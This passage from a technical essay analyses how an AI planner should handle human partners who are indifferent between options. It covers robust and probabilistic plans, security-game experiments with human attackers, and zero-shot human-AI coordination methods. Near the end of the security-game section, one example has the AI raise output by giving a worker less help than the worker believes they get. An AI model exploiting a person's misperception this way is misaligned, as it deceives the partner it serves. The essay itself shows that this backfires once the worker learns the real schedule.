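But the probability may be badly wrong. At $x=0.8$, station A is better for the worker by 2, and a worker with a precision of 5 would go to B about once in 22,000 days. No realistic amount of data could confirm that figure. If the worker forgets to check the schedule one day in fifty and picks at random on those days, they will go to B about once in a hundred days. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than 200, although both describe someone who nearly always goes to A.

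When a response could cause serious harm, the designer should not let a high average offset that harm. It is safer to set a limit that every schedule must respect, or to make the response physically impossible.

### Between the average and the worst case

Several compromises use probabilities but rely on them less. The simplest puts a weight $\theta$ on the best tied response and the rest on the worst:

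$$\max_x\Big[\theta\max_{y\in BR(x)}L(x,y)+(1-\theta)\min_{y\in BR(x)}L(x,y)\Big]$$

Salas and Svensson call such mixtures moderate approaches. *Strong-Weak Stackelberg Problems in Finite Dimensional Spaces* (Aboussoror and Loridan, 1995) describes an early compromise that also includes the optimistic and pessimistic problems as special cases. In the example with two stations, $\theta$ equals $q$, but when more than two responses are tied, the formula ignores those between the best and the worst.

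The AI can also list several plausible distributions and choose the plan whose lowest expected payoff across them is highest. If the list has only one distribution, this is the probabilistic assumption. If it includes every distribution over the tied responses, this is the pessimistic assumption, because one of those distributions puts all the probability on the worst response. If it includes every distribution over the near-ties, this is the δ-robust problem.

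Suppose the AI knows only that the worker's precision is between 2 and 10. The cautious schedule is $x=0.61$, which earns 5.78 if the precision is 2 and 6.34 if it is 10. If the AI instead treats 2 and 10 as equally likely and maximises the average, it chooses $x=0.53$, which earns 5.59 if the precision is 2 and 6.81 if it is 10. Rahman and colleagues compared the same two approaches in their main network and got practically identical results, so the choice may matter only in some tasks.

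The list should contain only distributions that the designer considers plausible. If it also includes a completely random worker, the cautious AI goes back to $x=0.4$ and expects 4.2. No margin can influence a random worker, so the AI no longer leaves one, and it loses the benefit that a margin would have brought with every other worker.

A designer can also guard against bad days by maximising the average output over the worst tenth of days, a measure known as conditional value at risk. For a worker with a precision of 5, this moves the best schedule from 0.526 to about 0.62. Average output on the worst tenth of days rises from 4.46 to 6.07, while the overall average falls from 6.61 to 6.26. The measure is another worst case, the lowest average output under any distribution that makes no response more than ten times as likely as the logit formula does.

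The AI becomes more pessimistic as it looks at a smaller share of days. If only tied responses have a positive probability, it ends up making the pessimistic assumption. The logit formula gives every response a positive probability, so with a logit worker the AI eventually reaches the maximin policy.

A designer who does not trust any of the probabilities can still compare plans by how much the result depends on the human's response. Yu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework for Implementation Risk in Bilevel Decision Problems*, calculates two numbers for each decision: the best result that a near-best response could bring, and the spread between the best and worst such results. Yu then discards a decision if another has at least as good a best result and no larger a spread, and is strictly better on at least one of the two. With a tolerance of 0.1, the best result is 7.6 and the spread is 6.8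 at $x=0.40$, while just above 0.42 the best result is about 7.48 and the spread is 0. The AI can therefore remove the whole spread by lowering the best result by about 0.12.

The trade-off is less favourable when people choose from a continuous range. If a worker's payoff falls with the square of the distance from their ideal pace, a tolerance of 0.01 lets the pace vary by 0.1 in either direction, and a tolerance of 0.0001 still lets it vary by 0.01. Yu proves that in such cases the spread shrinks at least as fast as the square root of the tolerance. It may shrink no faster, so even a worker who gives up almost nothing can noticeably affect the AI's result.

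## Experiments with human opponents in security games

The evidence so far for robust and logit plans comes from proofs and simulated followers. Between 2010 and 2013, researchers at the University of Southern California and elsewhere tested both kinds of plan, along with optimistic plans, against people. The subjects played attackers in small security games and earned money by beating the planner. The software is old, but the subjects' choices still show what people do when a plan leaves them indifferent between options.

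### Why good coverage leaves targets tied

The attacker in a security game sees how likely each target is to be guarded and then picks one. Suppose the attacker gains $R_t$ at target $t$ if no guard is there, and gets a penalty $P_t$, a negative number, if one is. With a guard there a share $x_t$ of the time, the target is worth this much to the attacker:

$$F(x,t)=(1-x_t)\,R_t+x_t\,P_t$$

The defender's payoff has the same form, with a reward for catching the attacker and a penalty for missing them. More guarding makes a target worse for the attacker and better for the defender.

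Guards are scarce, so a defender who plans well moves them from less attractive targets to the most attractive one until several are equally attractive to the attacker. An attack on one of these may still harm the defender far more than an attack on another.

In 2007, Los Angeles International Airport began scheduling its security staff with DOBSS, a program that plans in this way and makes the optimistic assumption about ties.

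### Eight doors and three guards

Pita and colleagues represented the airport's eight terminals as eight doors with treasure behind them and three pirates on guard. In total, 218 students played 2,960 games. In the main experiment, students started with $8 and gained or lost 15 cents per point. The screen showed both sides' payoffs for every door. Depending on the condition, students saw zero, five or twenty of the guards' earlier positions, or the exact probability of a guard at each door. Students in the last condition were closest to a follower who sees the leader's commitment.

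In three of the four games, the researchers chose payoffs that would hurt a defender who relied on the optimistic prediction. If the attacker gave up a tiny amount to pick a different door, the defender would get between −1.30 and −1.96 on average, and between −3.16 and −4.56 at worst. The fourth game was zero-sum, so whatever one side gained, the other lost.

COBRA, the researchers' robust program, considers every door within 2.5 points of the attacker's best and plans for the one that is worst for the defender. The table compares COBRA's plan for the first game with DOBSS's, with each door's value calculated from the guard probabilities in the paper.

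| Door | Attacker's prize | DOBSS: worth to attacker | DOBSS: worth to defender | COBRA: worth to attacker | COBRA: worth to defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | −5.00 | 0.79 | −4.58 |
| 2 | 9 | 1.38 | −0.97 | 0.80 | −0.42 |
| 3 | 5 | 1.38 | 0.36 | 3.30 | −0.36 |
| 4 | 6 | 1.38 | −1.38 | 0.80 | −0.79 |
| 5 | 7 | 1.38 | 0.06 | 1.85 | −0.36 |
| 6 | 1 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.79 | −0.86 |
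| 7 | 10 | 1.38 | 0.39 | 2.26 | −0.36 |
| 8 | 3 | 1.38 | −4.57 | 0.79 | −3.69 |

DOBSS leaves six doors tied for the attacker and assumes an attack on door 7. COBRA makes doors 3, 5 and 7 clearly better for the attacker than the rest, and the defender does equally well whichever of the three the attacker picks.

Pita and colleagues counted how often subjects chose a door at least as good for the defender as the program had expected. When subjects knew the exact probabilities, this happened 12.5 per cent of the time against DOBSS and 70 per cent of the time against COBRA. The comparison favours COBRA, because three of the eight doors count as a success for it and only one for DOBSS. Random choice among the doors would give 37.5 per cent for COBRA and 12.5 per cent for DOBSS. Maximin guards against every possible choice, so its rate is 100 per cent by definition, but it guarantees the defender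 a payoff of only −1.63.

Subjects facing DOBSS seem to have broken ties without regard for the defender. One in eight picked door 7, and an even split among the six tied doors would give one in six. But the 30 per cent who chose a door outside COBRA's three gave up at least 2.5 points on average, or about 38 cents, which is too much to call a tie.

### When caution paid and when it didn't

DOBSS had an expected payoff of 0.39 in the first game but averaged −2.19 with fully informed subjects. A version of COBRA with an extra correction for misperception averaged −0.33.

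In the third game, DOBSS did significantly better than every other plan in the original comparison. Its predicted payoff was −0.21 and its actual payoff was about −1.5. The robust plan for this game was worth −1.66 to the defender at five of the eight doors, so it would have done worse than DOBSS even if every subject had chosen one of those five. Caution lowered the planned payoff by 1.45, while the subjects' departures from the optimistic prediction lowered DOBSS's payoff by only about 1.3. In the first game, the corresponding reductions were 0.75 and about 2.6.

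### Robustness or anchoring

COBRA's correction is for anchoring. People who know little about a set of possibilities tend to treat them as equally likely, and they are slow to move away from that starting point. COBRA assumes that an attacker's estimate of the coverage is a weighted average of an even spread and the truth. With three guards and eight doors, an even spread puts a guard at each door 37.5 per cent of the time, so the attacker perceives

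$$x'_t=0.375\,\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,x_t$$

where $\alpha$ runs from 0 for someone who sees the coverage correctly to 1 for someone who has seen nothing.

The correction clearly helped when subjects had no information. In the second game, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 increased the defender's average payoff from −1.46 to 0.7. The plan for $\alpha=1$ keeps the three guards permanently at the doors with the three largest prizes. It works only as long as attackers don't know this, because an attacker who chose door 2 would meet no guard and the defender would lose 10.

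COBRA did better with a correction, $\alpha$, even when subjects were fully informed and should have needed none. In the first game, an $\alpha$ of 0.37 raised the share of expected choices from 70 to 95 per cent. When the researchers pooled the first two games, COBRA with a fixed correction did significantly better than every other plan, including COBRA without it. They then retested the third game with 40 new subjects and an $\alpha$ of 0.5, and COBRA scored −1.35, slightly better than DOBSS. However, they ran this test after seeing DOBSS win, and they report no significance test for the comparison.

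Pita and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to reason about guards who are spread almost evenly, and that the correction helps by making the coverage simpler. If so, the correction's success with informed subjects has little to do with anchoring. The evidence that robustness helps on its own is weaker. COBRA without the correction beat DOBSS in the first two games when subjects had 20 observations or full information, but the researchers' significance tests are for the corrected versions.

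### How people broke the ties

In *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013) repeated the first three games with online workers who saw the exact guard probabilities. Most versions had more than 80 players, who earned or lost a cent per point and learned their results only at the end. The paper lists how many people chose each door, which shows how they broke the ties that DOBSS had created.

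| Game | Tied doors | Chose the tied door DOBSS expected | Chose another tied door | Chose a door with no guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 28% | 40% | 32% |
| Second | 7 | 28% | 53% | 18% |
| Third | 7 | 23% | 57% | 20% |

The optimistic assumption was wrong about three times in four, though the door it predicted still got more than an even share of the choices. In the first game, 42 per cent of those who picked a tied door chose it, compared with 17 per cent under an even split. That door also had the largest prize in all three games, so people may have been drawn to the prize, and nothing suggests that they wanted to help the defender.

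The last column does not show tie-breaking in the strict sense, because an unguarded door gave 1 point for certain, while the tied doors were worth between 1.38 and 1.88 points on average but carried a risk of losing points. Many people probably preferred the sure point, and the defender's model did not account for that preference. With the precision that Yang and colleagues had fitted to earlier players, the logit formula predicts that only 21 per cent of people would choose one of the two unguarded doors in the first game.

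### Planning for a logit attacker

The new program in these experiments was BRQR, which maximises the defender's expected payoff against an attacker who follows the logit formula. Multiplying the share of people at each door by what that door was worth gives the defender's average payoff under each plan:

| Plan | First game | Second game | Third game |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOBSS, as predicted | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
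| DOBSS, with people | −1.3 | −1.0 | −1.9 |
| Maximin, with people | −1.3 | −1.4 | −1.8 |
| COBRA, with people | −0.8 | −1.1 | −1.3 |
| BRQR, with people | −0.5 | −0.7 | −1.0 |

The optimistic and maximin plans did about equally badly overall. In the third game, DOBSS had led with Pita and colleagues' students but did not lead with the online workers, mostly because a fifth of the workers chose the unguarded door, where the defender lost 5.

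Yang and colleagues tested seven games in all. With the fitted precision of 0.55, BRQR did significantly better than maximin in all seven, better than DOBSS in six and better than COBRA in five. It was never significantly worse than any of them.

COBRA did poorly partly because its sharp threshold ignores any door just outside the range of about 2.5 points. In one of the other games, COBRA put no guard at a target where the attacker could gain only 1 point. Even so, 14 per cent of people attacked it, and the defender lost 6 points each time. BRQR assigns every target some probability of attack, so it guarded this one about a sixth of the time, and only 2 to 6 per cent of people attacked it.

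BRQR had a milder version of the same flaw. In one of four further games, its plan guarded one target only 5 per cent of the time, and 16 per cent of people attacked it. Yang and colleagues then changed the formula to give extra weight to the least guarded target. The new plan guarded that target 35 per cent of the time, and nobody attacked it. The change raised the defender's payoff significantly in two of the four games and made no clear difference in the other two.

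### A robust plan without a threshold

James Pita's answer to BRQR was another robust program, MATCH. Pita (2012), in *The Human Element*, replaced COBRA's threshold with a sliding limit. If the attacker makes a choice that is worse for them than their best response, the defender's loss may be at most $\beta$ times the attacker's. Writing $V$ for the payoff that the leader plans for, the condition is

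$$V-L(x,y)\ \le\ \beta\,\Big(\max_{y'}F(x,y')-F(x,y)\Big)\quad\text{for every } y$$

At an exact tie the right-hand side is zero, so every tied response must be worth at least $V$ to the leader. MATCH is therefore pessimistic about ties, but it allows the leader's payoff to fall further below $V$ for responses that are worse for the follower. With $\beta=0$ it becomes maximin, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches the optimistic solution.

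Pita set $\beta$ to 1, which is reasonable when both sides' payoffs run from −10 to 10 but would be far too strict at the two stations. The AI would have to keep the helper at A 92 per cent of the time and could plan for an output of only about 4.5, because a trip to B reduces the AI's payoff much more than the worker's. With $\beta=10$, the AI would keep the helper at A about 52 per cent of the time, close to the 53 per cent that was best for a logit worker with a precision of 5, and could plan for an output of 6.9.

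Pita compared MATCH with BRQR in 100 new games, each with 25 to 42 online players. MATCH did significantly better in 42, BRQR did better in 6, and there was no clear difference in the other 52. The logit formula described these players poorly, since their choices differed significantly from its predictions in 83 of the 100 games.

BRQR's precision of 0.75 might have been wrong for these games, so Pita fitted a new value for each of 15 games and ran them again with 41 people. MATCH was still significantly better in eight, with no clear difference in the other seven. All 15 came from the 42 games that MATCH had won, so some of its wins were likely to disappear when the games were repeated, whatever BRQR's precision. The fitted values ranged from 0.01 to 1.39, which makes it hard to measure precision in one task and use it in another.

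### A better model of the attacker

In 2013, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, asked whether modelling the attacker was still worthwhile if a program that avoided it could win. They kept the logit formula but changed what counts as a better option. Their model, SUQR, replaces the attacker's expected payoff with a weighted sum of the three numbers on the screen:

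$$\hat U_t=w_1x_t+w_2R_t+w_3P_t$$

The probability of an attack on target $t$ is then proportional to $e^{\hat U_t}$. From the choices of 33 people in ten games, the researchers estimated weights of −9.85 for the guard probability, 0.37 for the prize and 0.15 for the penalty, so raising the guard probability by ten percentage points deters people as much as cutting the prize by 2.7 points. Someone calculating expected payoffs would not add probabilities and prizes together, but Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people may use simple rules of thumb.

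The sum predicted choices much better. In a separate set of 100 games, people's choices were statistically consistent with SUQR in 51 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for the ordinary logit formula. A version that also included the defender's reward and penalty did slightly worse than SUQR, at 44 per cent. The subjects could see what the defender stood to lose from every attack, but including this did not improve the predictions. The two extra weights were small and positive, so if anything people leaned towards targets that were better for the defender, and they showed no sign of the spite that the pessimistic assumption might seem to describe.

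Nguyen and colleagues built a program called SU-BRQR, which plans for a SUQR attacker, and compared it with MATCH in experiments with 547 people and 11,102 games. They used 22 sets of payoffs for which the competing plans differed noticeably. The table lists a win only if the difference was statistically significant.

| Test | SU-BRQR better | No clear difference | MATCH better |
|---|---|---|---|
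| Online workers, 8 targets | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Same, with MATCH improved | 5 | 14 | 3 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 targets | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Same, with new weights | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The second row matters most for the choice between robust and probabilistic planning. When the researchers gave MATCH the same weighted sum in place of expected payoffs and used SUQR to choose $\beta$, most of SU-BRQR's lead disappeared. Much of that lead therefore came from a better model of what attackers cared about, which can improve either kind of plan.

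The experts were current or former members of an Israeli military intelligence unit. Their fitted logit precision was somewhat higher than the online workers' (0.91 against 0.77), but they were still far from the perfect attacker that DOBSS assumes. SU-BRQR had a higher average payoff than DOBSS against them in all 22 games, and the difference was significant in 19. SU-BRQR used the weights from the online workers, so the model still worked with a very different group of players.

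The fitted weights would probably predict people's choices less well if the coverage changed a lot. For the first of Pita and colleagues' games, they predict that 86 per cent of people would choose the two doors that DOBSS left unguarded, but 32 per cent did so in Yang and colleagues' experiment. The weights came from games against BRQR and MATCH, which rarely leave a tempting target unguarded, so a designer should be wary of using a fitted model to judge plans very different from those that produced the data.

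### From opponents to partners

An attacker has no reason to do the defender a favour, so the low success rate of the optimistic assumption in these games is weak evidence about a worker who likes the helper or cares about output, but better evidence about one who is indifferent. An indifferent worker still has to pick something, and the games suggest that they will often pick whatever stands out, such as the largest prize or the option with no risk.

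The experiments by Pita and colleagues and by Nguyen and colleagues also do not show how much of the difference between plans came from ties and how much from mistakes. DOBSS did badly partly because six or seven doors were tied and partly because people chose doors that were worse for them. The distinction matters to a designer because a small margin settles ties but does not address mistakes.

A partner's mistakes also have different consequences from an opponent's. In a zero-sum game, any choice that is worse for the attacker is better for the defender, so the optimistic, robust and maximin plans are the same. At the two stations, the worker's mistakes reduce the AI's payoff far more than the worker's own.

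The fitted precisions give a rough first estimate of the worker's precision. Attackers' payoffs ran from −10 to 10 and the worker's run from 0 to 3, so a precision of 0.77 in the games corresponds to about 5 at the stations, the value used in the earlier examples. A real worker may well be more precise than that, because two stations are easier to compare than eight gambles and the worker sees the results every day. Pita's fitted values for single games would correspond to precisions from about 0.1 to 9 at the stations.

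The anchoring correction is the part of COBRA that transfers worst. Suppose a new worker gives a weight of 0.25 to the helper dividing its time evenly. They then perceive a schedule of 0.393 as 0.42, which is enough to bring them to A with the usual margin of 0.1. The AI raises output from 7.48 to 7.64 by giving the worker less help than they believe they are getting. Once the worker learns the real schedule, B is the better station for them, and output falls to about 0.79.

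## Human-AI teams with several equally good joint plans

The attackers in the security games wanted the defender to do badly. When a person and an AI want the same result, ties are harmless as long as the person sees the AI's plan before responding. But teammates often have to act at the same time, and if they follow different plans, the result can be bad even though both plans are good.

In a variant of the two-station example, the helper and the worker can do both jobs equally well and care only about output. Each picks a station for the day without seeing the other's choice.

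| Output | Worker at A | Worker at B |
|---|---|---|
| **Helper at A** | 4 | 10 |
| **Helper at B** | 10 | 0 |

There are two best joint plans, and both produce 10. If the worker goes to A with probability $p$, the AI can expect $10p$ from sending the helper to B and $10-6p$ from sending it to A. When $p=0.5$, these values are 5 and 7, respectively. If the AI doesn't know $p$, the highest average it can guarantee is 6.25, by sending the helper to A with probability $5/8$. An AI that assumes the worker will follow its plan expects 10.

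A convention is a shared habit that selects one of several equally good joint plans, such as driving on the left. People build conventions by working together. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), which describes software for online experiments, pairs of people who repeatedly played a cooking game developed shared strategies, and their scores rose. An AI that meets a new person has no such history. Zero-shot coordination is the task of working well with a partner without having practiced together.

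### Training with copies

In self-play, an AI learns by playing many games with copies of itself. If $J(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ is the average score when the two partners follow policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, self-play looks for

$$\max_{\pi_1,\pi_2}\ J(\pi_1,\pi_2)$$

Training sets both halves of the plan, much as the merged linear program set the worker's station along with the schedule. All conventions that work among copies score equally well, so chance early in training determines which one the AI learns. One run may produce a helper that always goes to A, while another produces one that always goes to B. Each helper is optimistic by accident, because it acts as if every partner will break ties the way its copies did.

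In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) measured how much worse agents play with partners they did not train with. They used Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a top score of 25. Players see their partner's cards but not their own, and they give a limited number of hints about colour and number to help each other play cards in the right order. One type of self-play agent averaged 23.97 with the partner it had trained with, but 2.52 with agents that had trained separately by the same method. In one mismatched pair, an agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

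### Other-play

Hu and colleagues' remedy, other-play, stops an AI from relying on arbitrary labels. They explain it with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. An AI trained by self-play learns to pull one of the nine better levers, but two AIs trained separately pick the same one only one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11. An AI trained with other-play pulls the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that both players can single out without names or positions.

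The method keeps self-play but randomly relabels whatever is interchangeable under the rules of the game:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[J(\pi_1,\phi(\pi_2))\big]$$

Here $\phi$ is a random relabelling, and $\mathbb{E}_\phi$ is the average over all relabellings. A habit such as "pull the third lever" then has a low expected reward, because the partner's third lever is usually a different one. This replaces the optimistic assumption with the assumption that every relabelled version of the partner's plan is equally likely.

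Even if most people don't reason this way, the odd lever can still be the AI's best choice. If a share $r$ of people pull the odd lever and the rest spread evenly over the other nine, the AI earns on average $0.9r$ with the odd lever and $(1-r)/9$ with any other. The odd lever is therefore better whenever $r$ is above about 0.11.

In Hanabi, the five colours are interchangeable, so Hu and colleagues shuffled them during training, a method called other-play. This raised the average score between separately trained agents from 2.52 to 15.32. Twenty members of a board game club then each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, so those scores were a poor guide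 to how well it would play with people.

### A tie between tie-breakers

*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) showed that other-play can end in a tie. In its example, two players choose between two levers twice. They gain 1 each time they match and lose 1 each time they don't, and they see each other's first choice before making the second. Other-play has both players choose at random in the first round. If they match, they can match again by both repeating their choice or by both switching. Either convention earns 0.5 on average. But other-play has no way to decide between the two, and if one player repeats while the other switches, the average is −0.5.

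Treutlein and colleagues add a tie-breaking rule that scores every policy. Each designer trains several policies and keeps the one that scores highest. Treutlein and colleagues prove that this solves the problem as Hu and colleagues had posed it. But in their tests the rule was a neural network with random settings, which helps only if every designer uses the same network. They find this unsatisfactory, because agreeing on such a rule is as arbitrary as agreeing on a lever in advance. They would prefer a natural bias that all the players already share, such as a taste for simplicity, which would favour repeating whatever has just worked. An AI working with people has little choice but to rely on a shared bias of this kind, because people cannot adopt a random neural network as a habit.

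The general version of other-play also treats the two players as interchangeable. In the new two-station table, swapping the helper and the worker changes nothing, so this version would send each of them to A with probability 0.625. Expected output would be 6.25, the same amount the AI can guarantee without assuming anything about the worker. Other-play helps when one good plan differs in structure from the others, as the 0.9 lever does, but it cannot break a tie between plans with no such difference.

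It also needs a list of what is interchangeable. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) point out in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that finding these symmetries is computationally hard. They instead trained a chain of agents, each of which learns to respond to the one before it. Hu and colleagues had tried this without success, but by training the whole chain at once, Cui and colleagues got competitive results, including when the agents were paired with a program that plays somewhat like a person.

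In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether other-play still works when different programmers write the code. They trained agents with 22 versions of the software, 11 of which produced agents that played well. In a game called Yokai, agents from these 11 averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions. This suggests that other-play can work for teams of AIs whose designers have all chosen it, but human partners have not agreed to use it.

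### Training with varied partners

Another approach is to train the AI with many partners with different conventions. Strouse, McKee and colleagues introduced the best-known method, fictitious co-play, in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021). They first trained 32 agents separately by self-play, so that each could develop its own conventions, and saved a copy of each agent at the start, middle and end of its training. They then trained a new agent to work with all of these copies, which no longer learned, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

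The test was a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen and score by delivering soup. In an online study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with different AI partners. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered significantly more soup than teams with any other agent, including one trained with a model of human play, and people preferred the fictitious co-play agent as a partner. When a kitchen had two cooking pots, the fictitious co-play agent used both about equally, as people did, while agents trained by other methods strongly favoured one.

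Much of this success came from preparing the agent for unskilled partners, which mattered at least as much as preparing it for ties. Strouse and colleagues also trained a second agent with only the 32 finished partners, which still gave it a range of conventions. With a program that imitates people, this second agent made 4.7 deliveries per game, compared with 10.6 for the full method. With partners who moved at random, it made 1.0, compared with 8.6.

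Fictitious co-play also needs time to work. Treutlein and colleagues note that an AI trained this way for the lever game would pick at random among the nine levers that pay 1, since each of its training partners uses one of them. It would match a new partner one time in nine, but in a second round it could copy the partner's lever and succeed if the partner kept using it. People adapt too, however. If a helper and a worker meet at A and both switch to B the next day, they fail again. An AI that has trained only with partners who never adapt gets no practice at avoiding this.

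### Partners with private preferences

All the partners in fictitious co-play try to maximise the game's score, but people may want something else. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes a kitchen where players can make soup from three onions or from three tomatoes, which are further away. Every partner in the training pool learned to make onion soup. When a person started on tomato soup, the AI added onions to the pot and ruined the soup.

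Yu and colleagues' method, hidden-utility self-play, gives each training partner private preferences. A partner's payoff is a randomly weighted sum of events in the game, such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup. The agent that trains with this partner still aims for the true score and cannot see the weights. The researchers discard partners that behave too much alike, then train the final agent with the rest. When playing with real people, the final agent scored higher than agents trained with earlier methods, and the people rated it the most helpful.

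This method addresses unknown payoffs more than ties. A person who dislikes onions strictly prefers tomato soup, and a worker with a hidden liking for station B strictly prefers B, so neither is indifferent. Both problems require the AI to notice what its partner is doing and adapt. Yu and colleagues prove that any fixed pattern of human behaviour can be explained by some private payoff. This makes the method very flexible, but the designer still has to decide which events to include and what probability to give each preference.

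### How the methods stand in 2026

Newer tests show the limits of these methods. *PopGen* (2026) reports tests of agents paired with simulated partners who do only part of the work. When the partner filled the pots but never started them cooking, neither a self-play agent nor a fictitious co-play agent served any soup, and the self-play agent fetched a dish about 22 times per game. When the partner did all the plating and serving, the self-play agent put no onions in the pots, although that was the only job left. An agent using the paper's own method put in about five per game. Varying the random starting point evidently does not produce every kind of partner an AI might meet.

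*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) exposes the AI to a wide range of imperfect partners. In a study with 40 people, its agents scored higher than those trained by other methods and collided with their partners less often per soup delivered. Collisions show mismatched plans more directly than the score does.

The older methods also train an agent for a single kitchen. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, vary both the partner and the layout during training. They also have the agent predict what will happen next, which requires it to anticipate its partner. In one of their tests, two agents score only if they stand on the same one of two goals, which is close to the matching game discussed earlier. An agent trained in many layouts but only with copies of itself did well with a familiar partner,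 but it scored about half as much as Zhang and colleagues' agent with a new partner in a new layout.

They then had 73 people play *Overcooked* in two kitchens that their agent had never seen. The agent scored significantly higher than five other agents, including one trained by fictitious co-play, even though four of the five had trained in those kitchens. People also found it more adaptable and less frustrating. Its training partners had learned different conventions. For example, in a kitchen with a circular path, some preferred to walk clockwise and others anticlockwise.

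It is less clear that the agent does better because it recognises its partner's convention. By Zhang and colleagues' measure, its training partners were no more varied than those in fictitious co-play. They could read mainly the partner's general level of skill from the agent's internal state, not the details of what the partner intended. In one example of adaptation consistent with this, the agent put its onion in the nearest pot and left a skilled partner to fill the other, but with a weak partner it made sure that at least one soup got finished.

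### Fitting every plan or only some

These methods try to prepare the AI for anything a person might do. In *Incorporating Human Flexibility through Reward Preferences in Human-AI Teaming*, Bhambri, Verma and colleagues (2023) ask whether that is the right goal. They define human flexibility by the number of plans a person is willing to carry out. An AI could aim to fit all, some or just one of these plans. In the two-station example, the AI must be able to send the helper to B if the worker will go only to A, but if the worker is happy with either station, one plan is enough, as long as the worker knows which one it is.

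Learning is harder when an AI must fit more of its partner's plans. In Bhambri and colleagues' simulations, the AI learned what its partner wanted from comparisons between examples of teamwork. It performed worse when the simulated person switched among three policies than when the person always used the same one. The drop was larger in a task that neither the AI nor the person could complete alone.

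They also had 20 people prepare soup alongside a helper agent. In one condition, people could choose their own approach and adapt to the helper as they went. Six of them took the bowl the helper passed them, but only two of those six finished. Ten others ignored the helper's bowl and fetched their own, and all ten finished. In the other condition, people followed a plan fixed in advance. Everyone finished, in 46 seconds on average instead of 93, and they reported less frustration and mental effort.

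The study is small, and following instructions is easier than working out a plan, whoever the partner is. But the study does show that when an AI leaves the plan open, the person has to spend time and attention working out what the AI is doing, which team scores may not reflect.

### Focal points

Strangers can sometimes coordinate without a plan or practice. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked where two people should go if they lost each other in New York and could not communicate. People often solve such problems by choosing an option that stands out, now called a focal point. When they try to match a stranger's choice of a number from 1 to 100, many pick 1, 50 or 100.

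In *The Nature of Salience* (1994), Mehta, Starmer and Sugden compared people who simply picked an answer with people who tried to match a partner's answer. Those who tried to match agreed far more often. So the picking habits described earlier, such as taking the rightmost of several identical items, may not predict what someone does when they want to coordinate. A worker who would go to the nearer station when the choice didn't matter might choose differently when trying to guess where the helper will be.

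Focal points are also fragile. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) found that prominent labels led to frequent coordination when both options paid the two players equally, but were much less effective when the payoffs differed even slightly between the players. Each player then has a reason to hold out for their preferred option, or to give way because they expect the other to hold out. The same could happen in a human-AI team if the worker cares about output but also slightly prefers one station.

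An AI can use focal points with a human partner only if the same things stand out to both. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 language models 28 questions from earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They mainly measured how likely two randomly chosen members of a group were to give the same answer. When told to coordinate, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the best answer often depended on culture. The models relied more on features such as an option's position in the list or how central it was.

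More reasoning did not improve the results and sometimes made them worse. One model, GPT-oss-120B, often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option in a shuffled list. Asking the models to choose the option most culturally relevant to people worked much better, raising their agreement to the human level or above. The main comparison used open models from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better.

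This measure can also mislead a designer, because two groups can each agree among themselves on different answers. Suppose 80 per cent of people choose the first of two plans and 80 per cent of AIs choose the second. Two people choose the same plan 68 per cent of the time, and so do two AIs, but a person and an AI do so only 32 per cent of the time. The relevant measure for a mixed team is how often the AI's choice matches a person's.

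Aharon and colleagues came closer to this with a bargaining game that paired models with the recorded choices of students. Two players each divide the same set of discs, and both incur a penalty for every disc they assign differently. The students' average payoff was about 32 with GPT-oss-120B and about 19 with a smaller version of the model. Both versions earned about 28 themselves. The larger model mostly gave each disc to the nearer player, an obvious rule that many students seem to have used too.

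### Hints between people and AI

In Hanabi, researchers can measure how much partners communicate through shared habits. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) calculated the probability that each card played would fail if the player knew only the literal content of the hints and the visible cards, then compared these predictions with how often the cards actually failed. If players fail less often than predicted, they must have learned more from their partner's choice of hints than the hints' literal content.

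| Player and partner | Predicted failures | Actual failures |
|---|---|---|
| Person with a person | 31.4% | 5.3% |
| Person with the AI "Full" | 38.5% | 14.4% |
| Person with the AI "Intentional" | 37.9% | 17.6% |
| Person with the AI "Outer" | 40.6% | 34.4% |
| Simulated AI with an AI | 8.0% | 8.6% |

Full and Intentional choose hints by considering what the person will do in response, while Outer simply gives informative hints. The human pairs are not directly comparable with the mixed teams, because the human pairs came from a website whose community publishes its conventions, while the games with AIs came from a 2017 study. The comparison between AI partners is more reliable, because a random draw decided which AI each person played with in each game. The difference also appeared among people who had played with both Outer and one of the other two.

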